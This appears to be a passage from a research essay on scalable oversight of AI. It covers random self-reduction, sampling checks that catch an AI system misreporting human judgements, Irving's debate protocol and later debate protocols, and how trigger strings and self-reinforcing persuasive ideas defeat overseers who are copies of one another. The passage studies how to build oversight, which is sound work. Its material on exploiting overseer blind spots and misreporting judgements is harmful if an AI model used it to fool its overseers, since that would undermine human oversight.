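An overseer whose questions all had this structure would be much easier to use safely. No question would have a θ above one half, so voting would always help. An attacker who chose x but couldn't predict r would gain nothing, since the copies would see only random inputs. Testers could also estimate the failure rate on random questions and use it to bound the risk on every question, including those an attacker chose.

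Testers could look for some errors without knowing any right answers, by checking whether f(u) + f(v) equals f(u + v) for random pairs. UC Riverside calls a function "approximately linear" if at least 91 per cent of pairs pass. However, this kind of test cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass every time, because multiplying by 8 is also linear.

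### Why few ordinary questions have this structure

Random self-reduction replaces a question with questions about random inputs, whose answers can be combined to answer the original. This works for some of the arithmetic in a tree. A copy who needs 3 × 5019 could pick a random number r, ask for 3 × (5019 + r) and 3 × r, and subtract. But nobody can add a random number to "Is the tram line worth its cost?" and subtract it from the answer. Rewording the question is a weak substitute because every version is still about the same tram line, and an overseer with a blind spot about tram lines might fail on all of them.

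Mathematicians can give any table of answers a similar structure by turning it into a polynomial that matches the table at the original questions and has values at many other points. If the polynomial has degree d, its value at x can be computed from its values at d + 1 other points on a random line through x. Each of these points is random, so the result is wrong with probability at most (d + 1)p. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses polynomials to check a long computation that draws on a database, with only one query to the database's polynomial.

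That query can land on a point with no entry in the database. Someone with the whole database can calculate the value there, but an overseer can't, because the point isn't a question in any language. Calculating it would require the overseer's answers to all the real questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* likewise calls it implausible that such methods could work for human judgement, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" behind it.

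Another result by Chen and colleagues requires less of the overseer. An AI system carries out a computation that uses many human judgements, and a checker compares a random sample of these with what the human actually says. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. If more than that are wrong, a sample of 2/ε misses all of them with probability at most

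(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≈ 13.5 per cent.

With ε at 1 per cent, that is 200 checks. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. They leave open how to turn this idea into a theory and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

The checks catch an AI system that misreports the overseer's judgements, but they don't catch the overseer's own mistakes. Robustness still protects the output if the overseer gets no more than a fraction ε of the judgements wrong. A single question that the overseer gets wrong would exceed this limit if it recurred at half of the nodes, which is a good reason to vary the wording of common questions before choosing an answer to save.

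### Irving's protocol

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a form of debate that allows for human errors in unknown places. One AI system, Alice, defends a statement, and another, Bob, attacks it. The debate is based on a tree of questions that would give a safe answer if a human answered every question correctly, but the tree is too large to run in full.

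The protocol has four parts:

1. The human is a noisy oracle, who may give different answers when asked the same question twice.
2. Developers assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, without knowing which ones.
3. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ.
4. Whenever the debate uses the human's answer to a question in this set, Bob may replace it with any other answer.

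Asking the same question repeatedly averages out random errors but not systematic ones. In the debate that Holland and colleagues study, for example, the judge settles a dispute by asking the same question many times and comparing the share of "yes" answers with the debater's estimate. If the human wrongly says yes 90 per cent of the time, a debater who estimates 90 per cent wins the dispute.

Bob's power to overwrite answers is meant to handle errors like this one. Suppose a statement is false but human errors make it look true. These errors fit within Bob's allowance, so he can correct exactly those answers and win. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument for the statement that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions.

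Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice may lose while defending a true statement. In a debate about 100 equally likely questions, with ε at 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite one answer. Alice then loses if her argument needs all 100 answers to be "yes". If 80 answers are "yes" and her argument needs only 51, it would survive even if Bob could overwrite 29. So a loss for Alice is more like a refusal to answer than evidence that the statement is false.

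A commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. Irving's assumption covers only errors whose locations are unknown, and Irving hoped other methods could handle the rest.

### Debates about unusual questions

Like any failure rate, ε depends on the distribution of questions. Irving warns that trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of which fall in the small fraction that humans get wrong.

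Developers could measure Bob's allowance against the questions asked in the debate. But the human's record on everyday questions would be little guide to their error rate in the debate. If nearly all of the human's answers there were wrong, an allowance of 1 per cent would let Bob correct very few of them.

If they instead measured it against everyday questions, Bob could overwrite the answer to every strange question, because all of them together rarely come up. This would protect against the human's errors, but it would also stop Alice from winning any argument that relies on strange questions, even if the argument is sound.

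Wei Dai raised an objection that shows how severe this second problem could be. The example replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually halt, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. Alice claims that a certain program T halts, and μ gives every program an equal chance. If Alice can't prove the claim without the oracle, her argument must rely on the oracle's answers about T and related programs. Those programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every answer that matters. Alice loses even if T does halt and the oracle never makes a mistake.

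Suppose only 1,000 of 10¹² programs have any bearing on T. Bob can then overwrite all the relevant answers if ε is at least one in a billion. Alice could reword the question by adding instructions to T that do nothing, but Bob could overwrite the answers for the modified programs too, as long as they were also rare.

Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but it seems to apply to many ordinary subjects. Questions about one city's tram lines, for example, make up far less than 1 per cent of everything people ask, so with ε at 1 per cent Bob could overwrite all the answers about them. Linear functions are an exception, because evidence about f(x) is spread over all the inputs. Whichever 1 per cent of answers Bob overwrites, at least 98 per cent of the possible values of r still give the correct f(x).

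The objection assumes that Bob chooses the set after seeing the question. Wei Dai asked whether this was correct, and Irving's reply covered only how to choose ε. But the more detailed version of the protocol starts with the question, which suggests the assumption is right. If Bob had to choose first, targeting T would be much harder. But Bob would then need to have found the human's errors on every subject in advance, which is as hard as finding the whole failure set.

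### Representing the overwritten set

Bob's set is also far too large to write down, since it has to include or exclude every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the original question. Whenever the debate depends on whether a question is in the set, someone asks Cliff, then resets Cliff to the saved state. The judge samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. Alice and Bob both continue from the saved state, so they can predict what Cliff will do.

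This uses the same property that causes copies to fail together. If Cliff's runs are exact copies, they always give the same verdict on a question, so Bob can't change the set halfway through the debate. Checking the size of the set takes more samples when the allowance is small. If ε is one in a million, the judge needs about three million samples without a rejection to be 95 per cent confident that Cliff stays within that allowance.

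The unsolved problem is that Cliff needs a good policy for the whole tree before the debate has explored any of it. Irving suggested building Cliff in stages as the debate moves down the tree, but didn't know how to do this. The same questions can come up in different branches, so the protocol can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

### Later protocols

Later work has focused on arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one claim. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, Alice breaks a statement into smaller claims, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and the human judges only the final round.

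*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has a simpler rule. Bob wins immediately if he shows that small errors could overturn Alice's argument, and otherwise picks one of Alice's claims at random for closer examination. Suppose a conclusion holds only if a majority of the published studies support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies as supporting it. That is at least a quarter of the studies Alice counted as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. If Alice had instead relied on 50 studies out of 99, a single error could overturn the result, so Alice would lose immediately.

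The chance of finding an error shrinks as the argument gets deeper. If each level is like the example with two thirds of the studies, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom of a ten-level tree is at least

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ one in a million.

The same calculation shows that, in the worst case, human errors on about a millionth of such a tree's bottom-level claims, weighted by how likely Bob is to reach them, could reverse its conclusion. The errors would have to fall on particular claims, but an attacker might arrange that.

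These protocols don't need a Cliff, because Bob doesn't overwrite any answers. Irving's rule was meant to let Bob correct the human, but these protocols don't allow that, because they treat the human's answer in the last round as correct. Wei Dai's objection to Irving's rule still seems unanswered.

### Trigger strings and persuasive ideas

How much rewording helps depends on what kind of question causes the failures. The commenter on Udell's post who worried about self-repairing patterns of thought contrasted them with trigger strings, the textual equivalent of flashing lights that cause seizures. The commenter thought trigger strings are almost impossible to eliminate but probably won't turn up unless an adversary searches for them, whereas the patterns can arise without one. Udell wrote that this had changed his view significantly.

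Rewording a question will usually break a trigger string. If the string needs ten exact words, and a rewording replaces each with probability 0.3, it survives only about 3 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three copies, each given a different rewording, would almost always defeat it. A persuasive idea can survive because a faithful rewording preserves its meaning, so translating the torture threat in Udell's example into French would leave it just as frightening.

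Suppose that exact copies fail on one randomly worded question in a million. Nine tenths of these failures come from triggers that work in 1 per cent of wordings, and the rest come from persuasive ideas that work in 90 per cent. Taking a majority vote across three different wordings cuts the failure rate to about 0.13 in a million, and about four fifths of the remaining failures come from the persuasive ideas. Adding more wordings would remove most of the remaining trigger failures but make failures from persuasive ideas slightly more likely.

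Self-repair makes a pattern even harder to remove by rewording. Suppose copies pass messages down a long chain. At each step, a message with the pattern loses it with probability 0.05, and a message without it acquires it with probability 0.2, because people naturally drift towards it. Far down the chain, the share of messages with the pattern is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 80 per cent.

If rewording doubled the chance of losing the pattern, the share would still be 67 per cent. A trigger string that nobody writes by accident would not reappear once broken. With the same one in ten chance of breaking at each step, it would survive 50 steps only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

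These numbers are invented, but there are plausible examples of such patterns. If a question frames a problem a certain way, each copy may pass that framing to the next. A gloomy message may prompt gloomy replies, and an argument for working on something else may seem too important not to share. Irving mentions another pattern that matters for AI safety research: "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". An overseer with this bias would probably approve a weak scheme regardless of the question's wording.

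Rewording a question also does little when misleading material comes with it. For example, different wordings might not have helped the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study if they had still seen the same wrong answer from GPT-4.

The commenter thought that changing how the system works would at least remove self-reinforcing patterns more easily than trigger strings. For instance, a tree could give some copies different background reading, or ask them how a safety scheme might fail instead of whether it will work. This seems more promising than only rewording the question, because it can change how the overseer thinks about the problem. But the tree can't count a list of possible failures as a yes-or-no vote. Someone has to decide what the list implies about the original question, and another copy of the overseer could dismiss it out of the same optimism.
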